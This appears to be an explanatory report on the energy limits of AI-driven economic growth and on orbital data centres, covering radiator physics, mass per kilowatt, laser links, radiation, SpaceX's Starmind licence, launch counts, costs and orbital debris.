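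Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that the Earth could host 10⁴⁰ operations a year, enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers. Conventional silicon at its estimated efficiency bound would need about 67,000 TW to do this, well beyond the point where the oceans could be lost. Staying below that point would require machines much closer to the Landauer limit. If each operation erased only 30 bits, such machines could do the same work on about 26 TW.

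Many economists doubt that growth would come close to these limits. According to *Part 1*, most expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Besiroglu's opponent in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that none of these inventions could replace workers in general. Investment can add machines quickly but not people, and AI that could do any job would let it add workers just as quickly.

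Standard economic models predict extraordinary growth once robots can build power plants and computers without human labour. *Taking AGI Literally Bananas* (2026) describes a scenario with 100 million AI systems, each able to do a person's work, whose number doubles every year. In a common model where labour accounts for two-thirds of production, doubling the workforce raises output by 59%, even with no new equipment (the post gives a third, which is too low). Once investment in equipment catches up, the whole economy doubles about once a year. The post calls such results crazy. They could mean that people underestimate AI, or that the models fail in conditions so far from normal experience. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, growth in such an economy eventually depends on how fast computing grows, so any limit on power for computers would also limit the economy.

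A stronger objection is that some tasks may still need people, which would limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI did nine-tenths of all tasks almost for free, output could still rise 100-fold. If a quarter of tasks still needed people, and the other tasks were poor substitutes for them, output would rise only eightfold. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would reach 2,000 TW in the first case and 160 TW in the second. In the second case, the economy would run short of human labour before its heat caused one degree of warming.

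Demand could also run out. A reader of *Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Others replied that arms races and attempts to remake the world have no natural end, so building could continue long after consumers had enough. That is possible, but the fastest growth would then depend on conflict or unusual ambition as well as technology.

Binder argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. The input-output results support this for production, but they do not address whether governments would allow fast growth or whether anyone would want it. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thinks his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Regulation could slow it, though Erdil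 and Besiroglu doubt that countries would hold back for decades given such large economic and military rewards.

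## A one-megawatt data centre in orbit: power, radiators and mass

One megawatt would run about 400 of NVIDIA's current processors. Turyshev (2026), working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated in *Orbital Data Centers* that an orbital data centre delivering this much power to its computers can shed its heat with about 2,500 square metres of radiator, roughly a third of a football pitch. The radiators would weigh less than the solar panels, so heat adds mass but does not rule the project out. Slow data links and failed chips that nobody can replace would limit the data centre more than heat.

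### An orbit with almost no night

A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about 97 minutes. In most such orbits it spends up to 36 minutes of each circuit in the Earth's shadow, so it needs batteries, and larger solar panels to charge them. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev estimates that running through a 35-minute eclipse requires 4.9 to 9.7 tonnes of batteries per megawatt.

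A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. It passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite nearly always has the Sun to one side. At the right height and angle, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it facing the Sun as the Earth travels around it. According to Parrack and Moorhouse, a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground.

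Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite in this orbit would pass through the Earth's shadow for part of the year. Turyshev's eclipse formula implies that at 650 kilometres this would happen on every orbit for about three months a year, for up to 20 minutes at a time. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes eclipses in this orbit as absent or brief and seasonal, and Turyshev's main design has no batteries. Running the computers through the eclipses would take another 3 to 6 tonnes of batteries per megawatt. Pausing the computers would reduce the year's computing by less than 5%.

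### Adding up the mass

Power conversion, pumps, steering and communications add about 25% to the computers' own load, so the spacecraft uses 1.25 megawatts and has to shed the same amount as heat. The panels must start out larger than that. Turyshev allows for losses in the wiring, some charging of storage, and a 15% decline in output over the mission, which brings the starting requirement to 1.69 megawatts. Full sunlight in orbit carries 1,361 watts per square metre, of which the panels deliver about 300:

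1,690,000 watts ÷ 300 watts per square metre ≈ 5,640 square metres

The standard measure of such a design is its mass per kilowatt, the kilograms of spacecraft launched for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. For a one-megawatt spacecraft, this figure is the same as its mass in tonnes.

| Part | Area | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 5,640 m² | 16.9 kg |
| Radiators | 2,500 m² | 12.5 kg |
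| Batteries | | 0 |
| Subtotal | | 29.4 kg |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding, chip housings and other parts | | 5 to 30 kg |
| Total | | 34 to 59 kg |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary spacecraft parts. Even if the radiators weighed nothing, the total would still be about 22 to 47 kilograms per kilowatt.

Turyshev uses a single one-megawatt spacecraft to make the arithmetic clear, but expects real systems to consist of smaller satellites. Satellites of 100 kilowatts each, linked by lasers, would have a mass of about 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

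### How a radiator works in a vacuum

Although space is cold, it has no air to carry heat away, as taranis.ie's *datacenters in space are a terrible horrible no good idea* points out. A spacecraft has to radiate its waste heat, and a small surface radiates very little. At 77 °C, a chip package with a face of 100 square centimetres would radiate about 8 watts. An NVIDIA Rubin processor gives off up to 1,800 watts, so the spacecraft has to spread that heat over several square metres.

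Cooling is possible in a vacuum, even though a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. The vacuum stops air from carrying heat away, but it does not stop infrared light, so manufacturers also give the flask's inner walls a mirror coating.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the area a radiator needs. Each square metre of radiating surface sheds

net heat = εησT⁴ − q

Here ε is the emissivity, η is a factor for how much of the surface's view of space is clear, and q is the heat that the surface absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft. Turyshev sets T at 350 K (77 °C), ε at 0.90, η at 0.85 and q at 150 watts per square metre:

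0.90 × 0.85 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴ − 150 ≈ 500 watts per square metre

Dividing 1.25 megawatts by this gives 2,500 square metres.

The area in the formula is radiating surface, so a flat panel with a clear view of space on both faces provides two square metres of it for each square metre of panel. Parrack and Moorhouse count both faces, and at 77 °C their formula gives about 1,430 watts per square metre of panel. That is nearly three times Turyshev's figure, mostly because of the second face.

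Absorbed heat matters because one square metre in full sunlight receives more energy than a 77 °C surface emits. Turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun avoids most of this sunlight. White paint also helps, because it reflects sunlight but emits infrared well. Parrack and Moorhouse assume a paint that absorbs only 9% of sunlight, so their radiator works even with one face in full sun. They calculate that at 20 °C it sheds 633 watts per square metre of panel. This figure is slightly too high because they apply the same 9% to infrared from the Earth, but a surface that emits 92% of the ideal amount at those wavelengths also absorbs about 92% of what arrives. Correcting this lowers the result by about 8% to 15%, depending on whether one or both faces are exposed to the Earth.

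A satellite this low also warms the Earth, because about a quarter of the infrared that its panels and radiators emit reaches the planet. Turyshev's solar panels would absorb about 6.9 megawatts of sunlight, nearly all of which would otherwise have missed the Earth. About 1.7 megawatts of that would reach the planet as heat, which is somewhat more per watt of computing than solar panels in a bright desert add. The effect of one satellite is negligible, but a fleet drawing hundreds of terawatts would need much higher orbits to avoid warming the Earth.

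### Why the radiator cannot simply run hotter

The next table shows how much smaller a radiator can be if it runs hotter, using Turyshev's formula with 1.25 megawatts of heat and 5 kilograms per square metre of radiator.

| Radiator temperature | Net heat per square metre | Area | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 200 W | 6,200 m² | 31 t |
| 40 °C | 270 W | 4,700 m² | 23 t |
| 60 °C | 380 W | 3,300 m² | 16 t |
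| 77 °C | 500 W | 2,500 m² | 12.5 t |
| 127 °C | 960 W | 1,300 m² | 6.5 t |
| 227 °C | 2,560 W | 490 m² | 2.4 t |

The area falls even faster than the fourth power of temperature suggests, because the absorbed heat stays the same while the emitted heat rises.

The chips limit how hot the radiator can be. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so a chip must be hotter than its coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. According to Parrack and Moorhouse, modern chips slow themselves down at 83 to 85 °C, and the coolant is 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. They conclude that the coolant can be no hotter than about 40 to 60 °C. Turyshev's 77 °C radiator would be too hot for such chips. Running it at 40 to 60 °C instead would add 4 to 11 tonnes per megawatt.

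Some chips tolerate more heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) uses a limit of 105 °C for NVIDIA's processors. But hot transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage to work reliably. The paper extrapolates from NVIDIA's specifications to estimate that a processor uses 0.204 joules per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) with a 35 °C radiator, and 0.274 joules, about a third more, with 60 °C coolant.

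Running the chips hotter may not make the spacecraft lighter, because the extra energy cancels the saving in radiator mass. On Turyshev's assumptions, panels and radiators together would weigh about 43 tonnes with a 35 °C radiator and about 45 tonnes for the same computing at 60 °C, because the hotter spacecraft would have to generate and shed a third more power. Nobody has measured the efficiencies behind these figures at the lower temperatures.

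Elon Musk has suggested raising chip temperatures by 20% in kelvin, which would halve the radiator area, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature and 1.2⁴ is about 2. The World Economic Forum (2026) notes that chips would then run 50 to 70 °C hotter, which current chips could not survive. A heat pump could instead make the radiator hotter than the chips, but Parrack and Moorhouse judge that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

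Cooling also has to work for every chip. Hot spots on a chip can force it to slow down, so peak speed is a poor guide to how much computing a satellite can sustain, according to the survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026).

### From the space station to panels that cool themselves

The radiators on the International Space Station can shed about 126 kilowatts from roughly 645 square metres of panel. According to Parrack and Moorhouse, they shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the radiators for a one-megawatt data centre would weigh 96 tonnes, more than Turyshev's entire spacecraft.

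The station's radiators are a poor guide to what is possible, though. Engineers designed them in the 1990s to cool a crewed station, with ammonia leaving them at about −40 °C. A radiator at 20 to 40 °C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square metre. Engineers have also had little commercial reason to make radiators lighter. NASA has since built and ground-tested carbon-composite radiators, which Parrack and Moorhouse estimate could reach about 90 watts per kilogram, close to the 100 that Turyshev assumes.

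Parrack and Moorhouse themselves expect carbon-fibre panels weighing 2.4 to 3.6 kilograms per square metre, including pipes and pumps, to shed 175 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram. They conclude that cooling is unlikely to be a major obstacle, though they acknowledge that nobody has flown such a radiator. The lightest proposal here, which is preliminary, comes from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Each computing node would shed 2 kilowatts through a 2-by-3-metre radiator weighing 5 kilograms.

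Gaalema and colleagues go further and use the back of each solar panel as the radiator. Each panel is 1.7 metres square and supplies one kilowatt to a flat module of chips between its two faces. Behind the chips is a vapour chamber, a sealed cavity about 2 millimetres thick that contains a little water. The water boils where the chips heat it, condenses on the cooler parts of the back wall and seeps back through a wick. This spreads the heat over the whole panel without pumps.

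Each square metre of the back receives 367 watts of heat from the chips, 80 that leak through from the solar cells and 12 from the Earth. A surface at 35 °C can radiate this total of about 460 watts from one face. The solar cells run at 66 °C and shed the rest of their heat from the front.

| Radiator | Temperature | Heat per square metre of panel | Heat per kilogram | Radiator mass for 1 MW of computing |
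|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | down to −40 °C | 195 W | 13 W | 96 t |
| Turyshev | 77 °C | 500 W | 100 W | 12.5 t |
| Parrack and Moorhouse, conservative | 20 °C | 633 W | 175 W | 7 t |
| Parrack and Moorhouse, lighter | 40 °C | 866 W | 360 W | 3.5 t |
| Bargatin and colleagues | electronics at 80 °C | 330 W | 400 W | 3 t |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 35 °C | 460 W | 190 W | 7 t, including panel structure |

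Gaalema and colleagues estimate the mass of their whole satellite at about 9 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter or less of Turyshev's range. The radiator explains only part of the difference. Their solar cells produce about 500 watts per kilogram, compared with Turyshev's 100 for a complete array, and need no separate supporting structure. The cells combine thin silicon with perovskite, and nearly every other part of the satellite would also be a new design. The estimate includes no explicit allowance for cells weakening with age. Turyshev's figure is therefore the safer basis for a satellite built soon, while the lower estimate indicates how light later satellites might become.

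Radiator estimates can be compared roughly with satellites in operation. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimated that one of SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini internet satellites handles 40 kilowatts and would need 19 square metres of two-sided radiator at 370 K. The radiators looked a third to half that size in photographs. The power estimate is probably too high, because Parrack and Moorhouse's figures for the next Starlink model imply about half as much power per square metre of solar panel. That would explain most of the difference in radiator size.

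Long-lived radiators also have to survive punctures. The International Space Station's ammonia loops have leaked several times, and astronauts fixed one leak on a spacewalk in 2013. An uncrewed data centre would need many separate coolant loops, so that a hole disabled only a small part of it. The computers would also have to react quickly to a loss of coolant. Turyshev calculates that a 5-kilowatt module without coolant warms by about 0.4 °C per second, which would use up a 25 °C safety margin in about a minute.

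### Sending data to and from the ground

A laser link can send 200 gigabits per second from orbit to the ground, but only when a ground station is in view under a clear sky. Turyshev assumes that a satellite sees a station 20% of the time and that a further 30% of the capacity goes to finding the beam again and correcting errors. With four stations that each have clear skies half the time, the average is 26 gigabits per second. *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) gives a range of 13 to 26 gigabits per second. For a one-megawatt data centre running at 80% of capacity, the higher figure allows about 15 gigabytes of traffic per kilowatt-hour of computing.

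This rules out work that moves a lot of data for little computing, such as searching large databases on Earth or converting video files. Turyshev also considers most interactive services poor candidates, whereas Parrack and Moorhouse call inference a natural fit. Text needs little bandwidth, which supports Parrack and Moorhouse's view. At 0.2 joules per token, one kilowatt-hour produces about 18 million tokens, or about 70 megabytes of text. That is half a percent of what the link can carry, so even prompts ten times as long as the answers would fit.

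Chat users need a constant connection, so their requests would have to pass through relay satellites. Troch and colleagues calculate a round trip of about 5 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and about 80 milliseconds for one 10,000 kilometres to the side, where it is noon or midnight. A round trip through a relay in geostationary orbit would take about 520 milliseconds. People chatting would hardly notice 80 milliseconds, but the delay is a bigger problem for controlling robots and for AI agents that repeatedly use software on the ground. An agent that called such software 100 times in a row would lose 8 seconds.

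### Splitting a model between satellites

A 100-kilowatt satellite can hold about one rack of AI servers, and serving a large model efficiently may take several racks. Troch and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the work.

In the first, one satellite processes the user's prompt and sends its intermediate results to another, which generates the answer. This transfer happens once per request and is about 3 to 13 gigabytes in the examples given. At 800 gigabits per second, it takes 4% to 6% of the wait for the first token, even over 1,000 kilometres. At 100 gigabits per second, about the speed of Starlink's present links, it takes 24% to 31%.

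The second way splits each layer of the model between satellites, which must then exchange data at every layer for every token. In a model with 94 such layers, signals travelling at the speed of light between satellites 100 kilometres apart would add 63 milliseconds per token, limiting output to at most 16 tokens per second. To generate 100 tokens per second without much delay, the satellites would have to stay within about 1 to 3 kilometres of each other.

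Training a frontier model is much harder, because thousands of chips must combine their results after every step. The Google study *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each link between satellites would have to carry about 10 terabits per second. Google's laboratory test reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction over a short distance. Flying satellites close together allows faster links, because the laser beam spreads out less.

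The layout of the network also matters. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each group using about one gigawatt. On the ground, all 4,000 racks in one half of the network can send data to the other half at once. If each satellite can reach only its nearest neighbours, a flat formation has about 89 links between its two halves and a cubic one has 400. Even if each rack had only one link and all links were equally fast, the ground network could carry about 45 times as much data between its halves as the flat formation and 10 times as much as the cubic one. Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible, but that training frontier models there is unlikely to be competitive. A one-megawatt cluster could still train small models.

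### Radiation and chips that nobody replaces

Radiation damages chips gradually and flips individual bits in memory. At 550 kilometres, behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip receives about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. When Google irradiated one of its AI chips, the memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but the chip had no permanent failures up to 15,000. Thinner shielding leaves much less margin. Turyshev gives a dose of about 5,000 rads for five years at 600 kilometres behind a few millimetres of aluminium.

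Altitude also makes a large difference to the radiation dose. Parrack and Moorhouse expect chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to receive damaging doses within one or two years, even with shielding. Gaalema and colleagues plan to fly at 1,000 kilometres with only a few millimetres of plastic and silicon carbide around the chips. Their design would probably need a lower orbit or heavier shielding.

Bit flips are easier to handle. An advanced AI processor in low orbit would have hundreds a day, but error-correcting memory fixes nearly all of them. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per processor per year, or 4 to 40 a year across 400 processors. The operator can rerun an affected inference request, but an undetected error during training could spread through the model, so operators would need more checks and saved copies.

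Chips also fail for ordinary reasons. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 AI processors. Technicians replaced the broken parts, but chips that failed in orbit would not be replaced. At the 9% yearly failure rate that Parrack and Moorhouse derive from Meta's data, a satellite would lose 38% of its computing capacity in five years and average about 80% of its original capacity over that time. Its panels and radiators would outlast many of its chips. Failure rates in orbit could be lower or higher than this, because a satellite has no dust or humidity but more radiation.

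Robots could in principle make the repairs, though no one has run such a service in orbit. Turyshev estimates that each megawatt would need about 400 replacements a year, most of them planned upgrades, and 5 to 9 tonnes of supplies. With robots, spare parts and connectors the robots can handle, the spacecraft would weigh 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt.

If failed chips aren't repaired, inference can continue on the others, because each request is separate. Many of the failures would force a large training run to go back to its last saved copy and continue with fewer chips.

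## Plans for orbital data centres at scale: SpaceX, Google and others

Orbital data centres are very unlikely to relieve the shortage of power on the ground before 2030. SpaceX has a US licence for up to one million data-centre satellites. The full fleet would supply about 120 gigawatts to its computers, more than all the world's data centres draw today, but launching it would take tens of thousands of flights by a rocket that has reached orbit only twice.

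### SpaceX's licence for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied for the licence to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites. The company called the project a first step towards a civilisation that can use all of the Sun's power, according to an FCC public notice (2026). The agency approved the constellation, named Starmind, on 25 November, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The satellites would fly at 500 to 1,002 kilometres and communicate mainly by laser, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. They may use radio only for backup and emergencies.

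SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the whole constellation by 2040. These deadlines follow from a general FCC rule, described by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), that requires one satellite within seven years, a tenth of the constellation within nine, half within 12 and the rest within 14.

Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that, in its approval, the FCC required no financial bond, declined to review the environmental effects and took no position on whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. It accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for altitudes below 600 kilometres, although SpaceX intends to fly nearly all the satellites higher.

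Elon Musk presented the first design, AI1, in June. Its solar panels would span 230 feet (70 metres), and its computers would use an average of 120 to 150 kilowatts (Grush and Arroyo, 2026, *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*). SpaceX plans to build the satellites in a Texas factory with about a square kilometre of floor space. A later report, *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (SatNews, 2026), gives 250 kilowatts per satellite. The calculations below use 120 kilowatts, so the larger satellite could roughly double the constellation's power.

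### What has flown

SpaceX's plan depends on Starship, a very large rocket that the company wants to reuse quickly. Starship first reached orbit and released satellites there on 28 September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). It carried 26 of SpaceX's new internet satellites. On the next flight, in mid-November, the launch tower caught the upper stage as it returned from orbit (Kennedy, 2026, *Is Starmind Realistic?*). Recovering that stage is necessary for cheap flights, but SpaceX still has to show that it can refly the stage quickly and without costly repairs.

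Google is testing AI chips in orbit as part of Project Suncatcher. On 1 October a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched a prototype satellite, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, that carries four of Google's AI chips. The mission tests how the chips cope with launch vibration and with radiation and extreme temperatures in orbit (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, an AI model running on the satellite had sent its first response (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Google has not yet tested the harder part of its design, a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre that share work over laser links.

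The NVIDIA-backed start-up Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100 processor in November 2025 and used it to train an AI model the following month, according to the data-centre contractor Introl. China's Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025, each with far less computing power than a single current AI processor. The European study ASCEND, led by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, concluded in 2024 that orbital data centres were feasible but would need a rocket with a tenth of the usual lifetime emissions.

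| Project | Data-centre hardware flown | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX Starmind | None | First satellites in 2027, up to one million in all |
| Google Suncatcher | One prototype with four chips | Clusters of 81 satellites |
| Starcloud | One satellite with an H100 | A second satellite, scheduled for October 2026 |
| Three-Body (China) | 12 small satellites | About 2,800 satellites |
| Blue Origin | None | Radiation-resistant computers for government customers |
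| ASCEND (Europe) | None | One gigawatt by 2050 |

The chips that these projects are known to have flown draw at most tens of kilowatts in total. A gigawatt is at least ten thousand times more. The tests can show whether the chips survive in orbit, but they are too small to reveal much about cost or mass production.

### How much computing, and how many flights

One million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would supply 120 gigawatts:

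1,000,000 × 120 kilowatts = 120 gigawatts

A complete Starmind would provide about 120 gigawatts, or 1.3 to 2.2 times the average draw of all data centres in 2025, depending on the estimate used. At 2.5 kilowatts per processor, as at NVIDIA's Vera Rubin site, it would run about 48 million processors, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FP4 operations per second. A terawatt would take more than eight million Starmind satellites. If data centres' power use keeps growing by 15% a year, it will pass 500 gigawatts by 2040, and a complete Starmind would supply less than a quarter of that.

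One AI1 would weigh 4 to 7 tonnes at the 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt that Turyshev estimates. The next table assumes that each Starship carries 100 tonnes, which is roughly what SpaceX intends.

| Deadline (November) | Satellites in orbit | Power for computers | Flights since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 4,100 to 7,100 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 16,000 to 28,000 |
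| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 20,000 to 35,000 |

SpaceX would need 41,000 to 71,000 flights in total, with 28 to 48 launches a day in the final two years. If satellites last five years, the company would also have to replace 200,000 a year, which would take 22 to 39 flights a day for as long as the constellation operates. The table leaves out these replacements.

Lighter satellites would make the plan much easier. At the 9 kilograms per kilowatt that Gaalema and colleagues propose, the constellation would weigh about 1.1 million tonnes and need 11,000 flights. SpaceX seems to expect similarly light satellites. Canales reports that the company's prospectus for investors sets a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which would require "thousands of launches per year". With 100 tonnes per flight, 10,000 flights could launch 100 gigawatts only if the satellites weighed no more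 than 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At Turyshev's masses, the same goal would take 34,000 to 59,000 flights a year.

If 100 gigawatts of satellites were launched each year and each satellite lasted five years, the constellation would level off at 500 gigawatts, because new satellites would then only replace old ones. Keeping a terawatt in orbit would require launching 200 gigawatts a year or building satellites that last ten years.

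By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. If all of them carried data-centre satellites, they would add 0.25 to 0.43 gigawatts a year using Turyshev's mass estimates, or 1.6 gigawatts with the lightest design. Three full years at that rate would add 0.7 to 5 gigawatts. The United States alone could be short of 20 to 30 gigawatts of data-centre connections by 2030, so even this many launches could cover only a small part of the gap.

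SpaceX is building most of its computing capacity on the ground. Musk told investors in October that the company could add about 10 gigawatts of land-based AI computing in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). Matching that in orbit would take about 83,000 AI1 satellites.

### What launch would have to cost

Two detailed studies calculate how cheap launch would have to become. Their results look similar but aren't directly comparable, because the studies define cost per kilogram differently. Parrack and Moorhouse find that solar power in orbit would cost the same as continuous off-grid power on Earth when launch costs about $250 per kilogram. At about $50, it would be cheaper than any present source on the ground. Turyshev finds that an orbital data centre could compete at $250 to $1,000 per kilogram.

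| | Parrack and Moorhouse | Turyshev |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Power supply in orbit and on the ground | The whole spacecraft and the ground infrastructure it replaces |
| What the price per kilogram covers | Launch | Launch and construction of the spacecraft |
| Price at which orbit competes | $250 (off-grid power), $50 (any source) | $250 to $1,000 |
| Launch price today | About $1,500 | About $3,400 (a dedicated Falcon 9) |

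Turyshev's condition is

(launch + construction, per kilogram) × mass per kilowatt + links to the ground + operations ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

He puts the cost of ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt and the satellite's mass at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Dividing the cost by the mass, and ignoring links and operations, gives the range of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. If launch cost $250 per kilogram, it would come to $10,000 per kilowatt, which at the low end would leave nothing for the satellite itself. At $50 per kilogram, launch would cost $2,000 per kilowatt and leave $200 to $950 per kilogram for construction. An ordinary car costs around $20 per kilogram, so satellites would have to become very cheap by spacecraft standards but could still cost much more per kilogram than mass-produced machinery.

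Parrack and Moorhouse's threshold is easier to reach because it concerns only power. Turyshev's solar panels weigh 17 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, so launching only the panels at $250 per kilogram would cost about $4,200 per kilowatt. A data centre on the ground that pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $4,400 on electricity for one kilowatt over five years. Saving that electricity would therefore roughly cover the cost of launching the panels, but not the radiators, structure and everything else as well. Reducing the satellite's mass helps as much as reducing the launch price. The saved electricity would cover launching the whole satellite at about $110 per kilogram with Turyshev's mass, or at nearly $500 with the 9-kilogram design.

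Neither threshold accounts for debris, damage to astronomy or pollution of the upper atmosphere. Parrack and Moorhouse's comparison of power sources also omits the price of the laser links and the limited range of work that satellites can do. They estimate separately that an operator may need about 38% more panels, racks and cooling over five years, because it cannot replace the failed chips that this equipment serves. Turyshev's allowance would be lower after deductions for communications, operations, idle time and early failures, and his benchmark applies only to the United States.

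Turyshev concludes that orbit could first be useful for processing data that satellites collect and for computing inside communications networks. Serving users on Earth would require very cheap satellites that stay busy, last a long time and exchange little data with the ground.

The Google study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, finds that launch may cost $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. It uses a learning curve, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time the total mass launched doubles. If each doubling cut the price by 20%, going from $1,500 to $200 would take nine doublings, or about 500 times as much mass as rockets have launched so far. Parrack and Moorhouse instead expect launch prices to depend almost entirely on whether SpaceX can reuse Starship as well as it reuses Falcon. Succeeding at this could bring prices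 down faster than a learning curve implies, although SpaceX might not pass the savings on to its customers.

Companies' own assumptions about launch costs vary even more. Canales notes that Starcloud's plans assume $30 per kilogram, while its chief executive cited $500 in March. In the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 to over 3 times as much as on the ground.

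### Dates, and who has an interest in them

Early in 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. SpaceX's finance chief said in September that the first satellites would fly in 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). Both predictions could prove roughly right, but a handful of satellites in 2027 would provide almost no evidence about cost.

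Parrack and Moorhouse, who have published the most careful forecast, think orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. If Starship's development stays on track, they expect orbital data centres to match the cost of present ground-based ones between 2029 and 2031, slightly later than Musk's date. SpaceX would then still need years to build factories, launch sites and satellites. The forecast assumes no transformative AI. Robots that could build rockets and power plants without human labour would speed up both launches and construction on the ground.

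Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also criticised the idea that Starmind could provide much capacity. Musk dismisses the doubts about cooling and points to the 10,000 internet satellites that SpaceX already operates. They are good evidence that SpaceX can cool satellites in large numbers, though each uses much less power than a data-centre satellite would.

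Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. Starmind featured prominently in SpaceX's share offering, and SpaceX would earn money from launches even if its rivals' satellites succeeded. OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business. Canales used to work for Viasat, which unsuccessfully petitioned the FCC against the licence, and Amazon plans a competing satellite network. The flight arithmetic matters more than their forecasts because anyone can check it. It rules out putting a large share of computing in orbit by 2030, but not by 2040 if satellites weigh around 10 kilograms per kilowatt and Starship flies several times a day.

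### Collisions and debris

*The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* and other studies cited below treat these constellations as a problem for other users of the sky, with crowding the most immediate concern. According to *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026), the FCC received applications in 2026 for more than 1.2 million satellites, about 80 times the number now operating. If 1% of SpaceX's planned million satellites failed and drifted, the 10,000 dead satellites would equal two-thirds of the number now operating.

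A collision between two satellites produces thousands of fragments, which can hit other satellites and produce more. Above a critical number of objects, collisions create fragments faster than the thin upper air removes them, so the amount of debris keeps growing even if launches stop. An older calculation described in *Critical Sizes* found that orbits near 900 and 1,400 kilometres had already passed this point in 1999. It assumed that satellites cannot steer. Because modern ones can, the critical number now depends on how reliably they avoid each other and how many leave orbit when they stop working.

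Simulations often assume that satellites avoid each other perfectly. *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) points out that long-term studies behind the European Space Agency's debris policy give constellation satellites a 100% success rate in avoiding collisions. In a dense constellation, one satellite's evasive move can bring it close to a neighbour, which then has to move as well. These chains of moves become harder to manage as the constellation grows, because satellites have limited computing power for navigation and receive new tracking data only when in contact with the ground.

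Air resistance pulls a dead satellite down within years from an altitude of 500 kilometres, but takes centuries from 1,000 kilometres. This is why the FCC accepted the debris plan only below 600 kilometres. Moving the whole constellation that low would crowd a million satellites into a thinner layer, increase the drag on their large panels and lengthen the periods they spend in the Earth's shadow.

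Satellites cannot dodge small fragments because they are too numerous and too hard to track. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that low orbit contains more than a million fragments between 1 and 10 centimetres across, and that they can hit a satellite in a polar orbit at about 10 kilometres per second. At that speed, a 20-gram fragment has a million joules of kinetic energy, as much as a quarter of a kilogram of TNT releases.

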